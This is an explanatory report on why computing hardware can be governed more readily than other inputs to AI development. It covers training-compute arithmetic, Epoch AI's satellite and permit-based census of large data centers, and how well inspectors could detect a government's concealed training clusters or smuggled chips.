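# Why Compute Is Unusually Governable Among the Inputs to AI Development

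## The claim that compute can be governed

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) need data for their models to learn from, algorithms that direct the learning, skilled people, and a great deal of computing power. People in the field use the word *compute* for both the computing that trains and runs AI models and the hardware that supplies it. Compute governance means regulating AI through that hardware. A government might count the chips in its territory, subsidize them for universities, forbid their sale to a rival, or require anyone who uses a very large number of them to report it.

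Governments had begun to govern compute before anyone had fully set out the reasons for doing so. In October 2022 the United States barred companies from selling Chinese organizations the chips most useful for AI, and a year later an executive order required American developers to report their largest training runs. Sastry, Heim and colleagues made the general argument a few months later in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, research institutes and universities. In a summary for general readers, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues say it is healthy to suspect such a group of bias toward AI developers' interests.

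The paper's argument has two parts. First, compute matters to what AI systems can do, so a government with some control over compute has some control over AI. Second, a society that chose to monitor and restrict compute could do so, which is much less true of data, algorithms or people. Both parts are necessary. Talent, for instance, matters enormously to AI, but nobody has a good way to count it. Governing compute could be feasible without being desirable, and the paper has a whole chapter on the ways it could fail or do harm.

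### Chips, clusters and what they do

An AI chip is a processor specialized for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's H100, Google's TPU or Huawei's Ascend. Sastry and colleagues use the term only for high-end data center chips, not for the processors in phones and gaming computers. A cluster is a set of AI chips networked so that they can work on one job. A data center is an industrial building that houses clusters and supplies their power and cooling; most data centers also host computing unrelated to AI. Meta, Google and Amazon own their compute, but most AI developers rent it through the cloud, paying a company for time on its chips and sending them instructions over a network.

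AI developers use chips for training and inference. In training, chips pass a large body of data through a model while an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference is running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. One training run takes vastly more compute than one answer, but models produce so many answers that inference already took most of the total compute by the early 2020s. Amazon's cloud business put inference's share at 90 percent.

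In 2024, frontier-scale training (training with about as much compute as the most capable models of the day use) took tens of thousands of chips, while a few dozen may be enough to run one copy of a large model. A regulator might therefore be able to find the training run but probably couldn't find every copy afterwards. For that reason, Sastry and colleagues want rules on the development of models as well as on their use.

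### Why compute matters

The first part of the argument is that the compute behind notable AI systems has grown quickly for a long time, doubling about every six months and rising 350 million-fold in thirteen years. The amount of computing a dollar buys doubled only every two years or more, so most of the growth came from developers buying more chips. They bought more because the returns were predictable. In many areas of AI, researchers have found scaling laws, which are regular curves showing how a model's errors on its training task fall as its compute rises.

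*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on a family of language models, gives an example of how far such a prediction can reach. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Meta's engineers trained small models on budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP and fitted a curve linking compute to the probability a model gave to the correct answers on a benchmark. Using some older models as well, they fitted a second curve linking that probability to the benchmark score. They then extrapolated to a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four thousand times the largest of the small runs. The forecast was only slightly below the score the large model achieved.

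That was one benchmark and one family of models, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that performance on individual tasks can also jump without warning. A more serious exception, which they also acknowledge, is AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts how proteins fold. It surpassed human performance with fewer than 10²³ FLOP, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. A regulator who watched only the largest training runs would miss a dangerous model of that size. The claim that compute matters is therefore strongest for general-purpose models at the frontier, and those are the models for which Sastry and colleagues recommend compute governance.

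### Four properties

For the second part of the argument Sastry and colleagues rely on four properties of compute.

Detectability is how easily an outsider can learn that a stock of compute exists and where it is. The argument that compute is detectable rests on the size of large clusters. One cluster that Amazon announced before the paper appeared held 20,000 H100s. Nvidia's standard server holds eight of these chips and draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage or cooling. A cluster this large needs a building that may cover several football fields, and the builder needs permits and a power connection.

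Excludability is how readily someone can keep a given person, firm or state from using a thing. It goes together with rivalry, which means that one person's use of a thing prevents others from using it at the same time. A published paper has neither property. If a laboratory publishes a better training method, a thousand teams can use it at once without slowing one another. Anyone who downloads the paper can copy it at almost no cost, and the copies survive if the laboratory takes the original down. The US government ran into this problem in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

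A chip is both rivalrous and excludable. It performs a finite number of operations per second, and an operation used for one job can't be used for another. Whoever holds the chip can also shut a user out, if necessary by unplugging it. A hacker may steal time on a chip but loses access once the owner notices. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) says chips "can be given to or taken away from specific actors".

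Quantifiability is how well people can measure, report and check an amount of compute. Chips can be counted, and each model has a known speed, memory and rate of data exchange with other chips. Supply-chain concentration means that AI chip production depends on one or a few firms at several stages. In 2024 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells. Concentration strengthens the other properties because a regulator can watch a few factories and sellers more easily than many.

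Sastry and colleagues rated compute on all four, beside the other inputs to AI and beside the trained model that comes out at the end:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply-chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

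Data rates below compute because copying and sharing a dataset costs almost nothing. Algorithms rate below it because no one can control a method once it is published. Talent is hard to measure because citation counts, the obvious yardstick, vary by field and favor older researchers. A trained model is a file that its makers can release or thieves can steal. Trained models rate high only for concentration, presumably because few organizations train models at the frontier. These ratings are judgments on a coarse scale, and the argument depends on the four high ratings for compute much more than on whether another cell should read medium or low.

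### Two sums

Two short sums give the compute of a training run, and Sevilla, Heim and colleagues spell out both. One starts from the hardware:

compute = chips × speed × utilization × time

Speed here is the chip's peak in FLOP/s. Utilization is the share of that peak a real job achieves. Chips fall short of the peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large training runs.

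The other sum starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 is the number of operations, roughly, that each parameter takes part in for every token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, happen in the forward pass through the model. The other four happen in the backward pass, which works out how to correct the parameters.

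Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times the parameter count times the token count is about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure Meta published. The hardware used gives a second estimate. Meta reports 30.84 million hours of H100 time for this model, or 1.1 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. Nvidia gives the H100 a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, the 16-bit number format Meta used, and Meta's engineers measured a utilization of 38 to 43 percent. At 40 percent, the result is 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 15 percent above the published figure. Time lost to interruptions may well account for the difference. Meta logged more than four hundred interruptions during the run, most of them from faulty hardware, and an average utilization of 35 percent over all the hours would make the two estimates match.

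Meta used up to 16,384 H100s, each delivering about 400 trillion FLOP/s in practice. At that rate, the whole training run would take 67 days without interruption. Half as many chips would take about twice as long, so anyone who knows the size of a cluster can estimate the largest training run it could have completed since it opened.

An outsider can try to estimate training compute from the hardware, using evidence such as power supply and chip sales. Estimating it from the model's parameters and training tokens requires figures that only the developer has, unless the developer publishes them. Epoch AI prefers this second method when the details are available because it does not require guessing the chips' utilization. The European Commission (2025) describes both methods in its guidelines for developers of general-purpose models. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only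 some of the parameters, so the calculation counts only those active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses this method for Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and reports 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all the parameters would make the estimate about thirty times larger.

Sastry and colleagues write that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". That is true for someone with access to the chips or the developer's records, but it is harder for outsiders. Epoch AI grades the compute estimates in its database by their likely error, and the weakest grade allows for an error of a factor of 31 in either direction. Its GPT-4 estimate, which relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time, has that grade.

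Chips of different kinds can be added up in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing speed of one H100. Nvidia's older V100 peaks at 125 trillion FLOP/s in a 16-bit format, so eight of them make roughly one H100-equivalent. The comparison works only for comparable number formats, because an H100 runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. It also leaves out memory and networking, which utilization depends on.

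### What is physical and what could change

Compute is governable partly because chips are physical objects. A chip can do only so much arithmetic in a second, so it is rivalrous. It also takes up space, draws electricity and gives off heat. By the server figure above, the chips that trained Llama 3.1 405B drew about 21 megawatts with their servers. Changes in the market would not remove these physical properties.

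AI chips are physical objects, but this helps a regulator less than one might expect. Sastry and colleagues compare chips to uranium, another scarce physical input to a powerful technology, but note that inspectors can detect uranium at a port because it is radioactive, and chips are not. A running cluster is conspicuous, but a crate of chips in transit draws no power that could reveal it. Whoever holds a chip has the power to unplug it, and under cloud rental the holder and the user are different companies, perhaps in different countries. A government that wants to exclude the user has to act through the holder.

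The other reasons depend on how the industry currently works. More firms could in principle make advanced chips, though the barriers are high. ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Training requires large clusters because current methods have chips constantly exchange results. This is slow over long distances, so Meta put its cluster in a single building. The distinction between AI chips and other chips could also become less clear. In 2022, AI chips for data centers made up less than 1 percent of high-end chips and less than one in 400,000 of all chips, so regulation would only need to cover a small share of chips. But developers could also train a model on many linked gaming processors, though less efficiently.

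The authors expected this second kind of fact to change. They write that compute governance works best when a capability takes a lot of compute, when compute is expensive, and when using a lot of it requires a large data center. They saw long-run trends weakening all three conditions. Better algorithms reduce the compute a capability takes, better chips make compute cheaper, and training methods that need less communication would let a developer split one run among several smaller sites. Controls can also speed up this change, because a country cut off from chips has a strong reason to build its own supply chain.

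They answer by distinguishing a fixed level of capability from the frontier. The compute needed to match GPT-4 falls every year, while the compute needed to build the best model of the day rises, so as long as larger runs keep producing enough improvement to justify them, the most capable models will come from a few large buyers of chips. This answer is good if the danger lies mainly with the best models, but weaker if some fixed level of capability is dangerous in itself, because a model that can help design a pathogen remains dangerous as it gets cheaper to train. They accept this, and say that society should use the time gained through compute governance to prepare defenses.

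How much time that is depends on how well each property holds up in practice. The evidence on detectability comes from a public census of large data centers, studies of whether a government could conceal frontier-scale training, the training of a model called Covenant-72B across many sites, and the construction schedules that determine how much warning an outsider gets. The hardest test of excludability is the flow of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through smuggling, licensed sales and rental. For supply-chain concentration, the cases are the chips TSMC made for Huawei and Huawei's own Ascend line. The aging of chips matters to both excludability and concentration, because control over new production extends to the whole stock only as old chips drop out of use. The test of quantifiability is whether it works in law, where American export rules set limits on chip performance and several statutes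 impose duties based on the compute used to train a model.

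## Finding and measuring large data centers from public evidence

Most owners of large data centers announce them to investors, apply for permits and build in open country, so these sites should be the easiest to detect. If outsiders can't find and measure them, they have little hope of finding one that a government has concealed.

The most detailed public attempt is a census by Epoch AI. The group had already compiled a list of more than 500 AI supercomputers, mainly from company disclosures and press reports, and described it in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). In November 2025 it began a second database, announced in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), that uses satellite images and permits to check what companies disclose.

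### Finding a site

Epoch AI hears of most sites from news reports, company announcements, social media and other people's databases. A New York Times article, for instance, led its researchers to Amazon's data centers in Mississippi. They knew the sites were in Madison County but didn't have an address, so they searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They found a large patch with buildings that matched an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. When the images are inconclusive, a permit often gives the address. Researchers can also find other sites by chance, as they did when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio.

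From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse or factory, so Epoch's researchers look for three features in combination. AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment usually extends outside the building, in rows of boxes with fans on top. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in a line along the walls. A substation connects the site to the grid, though in China it is often enclosed in a building, with only the cables visible.

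Permits provide some details that images don't show. In the United States, a data center normally needs an air quality permit because its diesel generators pollute. The permit lists the number and size of the generators, and some applications include blueprints and the number of buildings planned.

The weak point is finding the data centers in the first place. An imagery analyst who worked on Epoch's census argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that analysts may not be able to find even very large data centers from images alone, because the buildings can look too generic. Analysts need to know roughly where to look, and so far they have usually learned this from news reports, permits and the companies themselves.

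### From fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity that a chip draws turns into heat, and the cooling equipment has to remove it. The size of the cooling equipment therefore gives an estimate of the power. Epoch AI took the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted curves that predict how much heat a unit can remove from the number of its fans, their diameter and the floor space it takes up. The power available to the servers and network equipment, or IT power, is then:

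IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead exists because lighting and power supplies also give off heat. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, from which the model calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The amount of water the towers can handle, listed in a permit for the site, converts to about 212 megawatts.

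The next sum turns power into chips:

chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server and network overhead)

On Nvidia's GB200 system, each watt for a chip comes with about another 0.74 watts for the equipment around it, an overhead factor of 1.74. Epoch needs to know which chip a site uses to make this calculation, but in most cases no one has disclosed it. Epoch therefore assumes that a company installs whatever chips it was buying about three months earlier. For a Microsoft site that opened in the spring of 2025, it assumes Nvidia's B200. Epoch then multiplies the number of chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers relative to an H100, which gives the site's size in H100-equivalents.

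Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be half or twice what the model predicts. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, the model's estimate was between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. However, Epoch had tuned the model on those same figures, so it will probably be less accurate on new sites. Epoch expects 80 percent of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

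Misreading the equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch first estimated the capacity of Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, unrealistic for a building of its size, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings pose a different problem because they have no obvious cooling fans outside but can still hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch expects such designs to become less practical as chips are packed more tightly.

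Epoch compares several sources when it can. It had six estimates of the power used per building at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses. Some came from reports of the site's power and others from Epoch's own models. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips, has a campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the campus's size using every step of the method.

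The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. In a satellite image from August 2026, one roof in the north zone had three cooling towers and several small chillers, and the roof next to it had no visible cooling. The roofs in the south zone had many more of both. AI servers tend to draw more than ten times the industry average power for their size, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the north zone was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and left it out. That left four apparently finished buildings, two in the south and two in the west, with room for 286 megawatts of IT power.

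Epoch then checked which of the four buildings were running and found signs of operation at three. One image showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, several fans had colored ghost images beside them, which appear when a fan is turning because the satellite records different colors at slightly different moments. For the fourth building, a local government notice reported a completion filing in September 2026, and Epoch expected it to open by December.

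Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the census page for the site, also scales each building's capacity down to match the share of server racks reportedly occupied in the Horinger district, about 76 percent. The four buildings then come to about 216 megawatts and the three in operation to 170.

Cottier and Bye estimated the number of chips from the campus's power, using estimates of Huawei's sales and assuming four months between sale and use. They arrived at about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Based on Huawei's disclosures, a 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100, so the campus has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

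The top of that range is nearly four times the bottom, which is reasonable given that no one outside the company has counted the chips. The occupancy rate is for the whole district, not for Huawei's buildings. Cottier and Bye also checked their answer against estimates of Huawei's total sales and found that Horinger would have taken about 11 percent of all 910Cs, which is plausible. But they had used the same sales estimates to decide which chips were in the buildings, so the check is not fully independent.

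Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, was easier to measure because its owner disclosed the chips. SpaceX, which has acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI, listed them in its filing to go public as 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors, then 110,000 GB300s, then an expansion of at least 220,000 more GB300s, with about 830 megawatts of server power in total. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* adds an allowance for other IT equipment and estimates 946 megawatts and 1.11 million H100-equivalents. Satellite images helped confirm that SpaceX had carried out the expansion. By June 2026 the site had enough cooling for about 850 megawatts of IT power and enough gas turbines for about 900.

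On those figures, Colossus 2 had about 14 times as much compute as Horinger. At the end of November, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts and 1.48 million H100-equivalents, or 18 times Horinger's compute. Power explains only part of the gap, because Huawei's chips do less computing per watt. The table compares five sites in the census, using the earlier figures for Colossus 2. The last column is compute divided by power.

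| Site | Chips | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Zhangbei, China | Nvidia H20 | 169 | 32,000 | 190 |
| Huawei Horinger, China | Ascend 910C, some 910B | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, China | Ascend 910C | 221 | 123,000 | 560 |
| Colossus 1, United States | Nvidia H100, H200, B200 | 340 | 276,000 | 810 |
| Colossus 2, United States | Nvidia B200, B300 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |

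A megawatt at Colossus 2 supports about six times as much computing as a megawatt at Zhangbei, so someone who knew a site's power exactly could still be far wrong about its compute. In June 2026, for example, Epoch AI listed Zhangbei at about 130,000 H100-equivalents. A month later, its *Alibaba Zhangbei* gave 32,000, based on an estimate that the chips are H20s, a slower model that Nvidia sold in China. The different chip presumably accounts for most of the change.

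According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking compute, because it is hard to determine a data center's power, number of chips or chip type from them. Epoch has since shown that analysts can estimate power fairly well from images. Heim and Pilz still seem to be right about chip type, which Epoch takes from sales estimates and company filings.

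### What images add to announcements and permits

The Federation of American Scientists' study is mostly about a different use of satellite images, checking company statements and permits. It has two cases.

In October 2024 Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt site in Ajman and would open it by the third quarter of 2025. A free image from the day before showed disturbed ground. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. But an image taken 18 days earlier showed that builders hadn't finished laying the foundations, and the steel visible from above was only nearing completion in August. The analyst acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The April announcement also moved the completion of the first phase to December 2026, which fits the images much better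 than the original date.

The other case is Colossus 1, xAI's first data center in Memphis. The company had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from a hired airplane in the spring of 2025 showed 35. The analyst thinks a satellite image would have worked as well. An estimate of the site's gas power based on the permit alone would have missed more than half the turbines. Residents complained, and xAI began removing the extra turbines. By October, when it had a permit for 15 permanent turbines, a satellite image showed 12.

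In both cases the analyst already knew where the site was and had a specific statement to test, which images are well suited to. Images are most informative during construction and show less once a building is finished, because during construction large changes are visible from month to month and the open foundations can show where rows of servers will stand.

### How much of the world's compute the census covers

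Epoch AI's database started with 13 sites, all in the United States, with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had delivered about 15 million in recent years, so the database covered about 15 percent of the world's AI compute. That share had risen to 26 percent by March 2026. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports more than 60 sites and about 27 percent coverage for July, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports 86 sites and 44 percent for September. The database had 99 sites at the end of November, and on December 3 Epoch AI put its coverage at 46 percent.

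That last figure has a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Epoch calculates the share by dividing the compute it has located by the compute chipmakers have sold, and both numbers are estimates.

Coverage tripled in thirteen months mainly because Epoch's researchers examined more sites, so much of the world's remaining compute may be possible to find with more searching. The census mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. Sites under 100 megawatts are numerous and less likely to make the news. Local governments in the United States typically put permits online, but practice varies a good deal elsewhere. Only three of the 86 sites in September were Chinese, and Globaia's *The Build-out*, a map made from Epoch's data, attributes this to the limits of open sources, not to where companies are building.

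Epoch looks for the largest data centers first, so its census is most complete for them. It thinks there are unlikely to be many larger than those it has found, though it may have missed one outside the United States. Coverage of smaller sites is patchy, but they can matter too. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on a 21-megawatt cluster, which is well within the size range where coverage is patchy.

### Counting chips by owner

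Epoch AI keeps a second count that does not depend on finding buildings. It estimates the number of chips sold, mainly from chipmakers' revenue and average prices, and then divides the chips among buyers. Epoch assigns Google's and Amazon's own chips to the company that designed them. Nvidia's chips are harder to divide among buyers. Nvidia has repeatedly said that about half of its data center revenue comes from a handful of very large cloud companies, and financial analysts have estimated each company's share. Epoch adjusts those shares to fit what the companies spend. For example, it raised Meta's share for 2025 from 11 to about 13 percent because the lower figure would have meant that Nvidia chips were a shrinking part of Meta's fast-growing investment.

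By this count, Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 14 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by then. Epoch also estimates how much xAI and Chinese buyers own, although it treats the Chinese buyers mostly as a single group.

A significant minority remains under "Other". Much of it probably belongs to smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI. Epoch AI names CoreWeave as the largest of these, with 850 megawatts in operation, and says there are at least dozens more. Government-sponsored projects made up about 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies seem to own most of these projects. The count also does not separately estimate chips smuggled into China. Nvidia's revenue would include most of these chips, so they are presumably in the total under some other owner.

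The sales count includes chips in small or unnoticed buildings but doesn't show where they are, while the census gives locations but misses about half of the compute. A government could do better than either by requiring sellers to report where each large order goes.

### Who uses the chips, and for what

Neither count shows who is using a chip. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. Outsiders learned that the site's main user had changed from the agreement, not from images. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* says only that the chips at that site, in Inner Mongolia, possibly belong to ByteDance, which owns TikTok. In September 2026 Epoch began publishing separate estimates of the compute that five leading AI developers use. These estimates also rely heavily on disclosures. Epoch AI could put OpenAI's compute at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents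 because OpenAI had published the total power of its data centers.

An estimate of capacity gives an upper limit on the computation a site could have done. At the speed Meta's engineers got from their H100s, the chips at Horinger could repeat the training of Llama 3.1 405B in about two weeks, and those at Colossus 2 could do it in a day. Both figures assume that all the chips work on one job, but Epoch AI notes that the owner of a large data center might not use it as a single training cluster, even if all its servers are networked together.

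Ordinary satellite images can show that a data center's fans are turning but not how fast. Thermal images, which a satellite launched in March 2026 can take at a resolution of 3.5 meters, might show how heavily the site's chips are being used. But they wouldn't show whether the chips are training a model or running one, such as a chatbot, because busy chips give off heat either way. To tell the difference, a regulator would need records from the site's owner or its customers.

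## Whether a government could conceal frontier-scale training

Most of the companies in Epoch AI's census wanted investors to know about their data centers, but a government that meant to break an agreement limiting AI training would try to hide what it was doing. It could train a model at an undeclared site, or at a declared site that was supposedly doing other work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate problems. Inspectors have to find the chips at an undeclared site, while at a declared site they have to find out what the chips are computing. An agreement has to deal with both, because a government that intends to cheat will choose whichever violation inspectors are less likely to notice.

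### How small a site can be before outsiders miss it

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviewed eight proposals for verifying agreements on AI. Six rely partly on satellites to find undeclared sites, but none estimates how small a site would have to be for satellites to miss it. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts. They think outsiders could find most sites of that size if the owners made no effort to hide them. Detection quickly gets much harder below that size.

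Cooling is the main reason a 10-megawatt site is harder to hide than a smaller one. A site that size gets rid of its heat through cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, yet it needs only about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do, so a row of towers next to a 2,000-square-meter building looks unusual. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

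Electricity records also become less useful as the load gets smaller. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and that 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than a tenth of a megawatt. An inspector looking for a steady 10-megawatt load would have to sort through the larger data centers as well as smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. A steady load of a tenth of a megawatt could belong to any of millions of American businesses.

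Koopmanschap and Barten cite one direct test of detecting data centers by satellite. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a classifier that identifies them in satellite images. In its test, it recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

Four sites are a small sample, since a program that recognizes half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The test also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so recognition could begin to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many larger sites the test included, or how often the program mistook an ordinary building for a data center. If it did so for 1 percent of ordinary buildings, inspectors would get 10,000 false leads for every million they searched.

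Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure rests on this single analysis. They take it as evidence that facilities of that size can be detected, not that smaller ones can't be, and note that intelligence agencies may do better than public research. But public searches have so far done worse. Epoch AI's coverage is already patchy below 100 megawatts, whereas Clymer's program missed nothing above 10. The 10-megawatt figure is therefore better understood as an estimate of what a thorough search might achieve than as a demonstrated result.

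### What a site of that size could train

An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so ten thousand of them running at 40 percent utilization deliver about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. They would take 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days, to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which is about two and a half times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. A hundred thousand chips would need about 29 days. The table gives the same calculation for other sizes.

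| Size of training run | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

Whether a site of 10,000 chips matters depends on what an agreement forbids. Four of the eight proposals limit the size of a training run. Two set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, which 10,000 chips would take eight years to reach. Another sets it at 10²⁵, which the same chips would reach in a month, and the fourth at 10²⁴, which they would reach in three days. Satellites that reliably found every site above 10 megawatts would be adequate for the two highest limits, at least against a government that used a single site, but would help little with the other two.

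A site this small, which outsiders would probably overlook, couldn't handle frontier-scale training by the standards of late 2026. Colossus 2, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, could do 10²⁶ FLOP in less than three days, while 10,000 chips would need 290 days at the same utilization. The smaller site could, however, repeat the training of Llama 3.1 405B in about 110 days. If models of that size are dangerous, a government could probably already train one without outsiders noticing.

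Frontier-scale training is also becoming easier to conceal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability about threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 10²⁵ in two years, which 10,000 chips could perform in a month. The paper also cites an estimate that the computing chips can do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. If that continued, a 10-megawatt site would hold ten times as much compute after five years, while its cooling equipment would look much the same from above. Together, the two trends would multiply the effective compute of a site with fixed power by almost five each year.

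### Why missing chips limit a hidden cluster

These estimates assume that the owner isn't hiding anything. If a government is trying to hide sites, Koopmanschap and Barten say no one can rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They offer little evidence for this range and say concealment still needs investigation. Outsiders have found and measured a site of this size in China, Huawei's Horinger campus, which has about 81,000 H100-equivalents. But local officials had published notices about it, which they presumably wouldn't do for a secret site.

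Counting chips gives a firmer limit, because a hidden cluster can't contain more chips than are missing from known data centers. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and attributed 15.7 million to companies it could name, 1.1 million to China, and 3.4 million to other owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could also trace much of what China and the other owners hold. That would leave roughly a million H100-equivalents, which is their upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

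A million is a high limit on the total compute a government could hide, about the size of Colossus 2. But a single site that large would draw close to a gigawatt, and outsiders would have a good chance of noticing it through satellite images or electricity records. This limits how much of the compute could be in one place.

The limit is only as accurate as the count, which doesn't show where the chips are. Treating a chip as accounted for because its owner is known assumes that the owner isn't helping the government cheat. The assumption is reasonable for Microsoft's chips in Wisconsin if the suspect is China, but poor for chips owned by companies that the suspected government controls.

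Smuggling can cause large errors in a count of chips by owner. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The count probably credits these chips to owners outside China. At the upper end of the estimate, this error alone would exceed the million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten treat as missing.

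The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, is more optimistic. Its *Plan A* imagines an agreement under which the United States and China inspect each other's data centers. Scott Alexander, who helped write some of it, reports in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group thinks the two countries could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, using customer records for those outside the largest sites. The other 1.5 percent would have been about 300,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The plan is set in a future with many more chips, so the number hidden could also be larger. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* puts the group's median estimate for a secret project at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone finds it.

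The group doesn't consider this fatal, because it calculates that a secret project with 1.5 percent of the compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That is reassuring if the danger is a cheating government overtaking everyone else. It is less reassuring if a fixed level of capability is dangerous in itself, since 300,000 H100-equivalents could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about ten days. Alexander accepts a version of this point, writing that such agreements will become impossible to enforce once a few scattered supercomputers can train a dangerous model.

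### Whether to track chips or data centers

Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors should focus on tracking chips and not rely on finding secret data centers. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. They think a state that had the chips could probably hide a cluster of that size, and they expect several such clusters will be able to share one training run.

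Scher and Thiergart have two other reasons for registering chips at the factory rather than searching data centers for them. First, most data centers contain no AI chips. When they wrote, AI accounted for less than a fifth of the electricity that data centers used, so inspectors who visited every large one would spend most of their time in buildings without AI chips. Second, some of those buildings would house a government's classified networks, and the government would be reluctant to let foreign inspectors in. Fewer than twenty factories make the chips, and inspectors could register them there before anyone could hide them.

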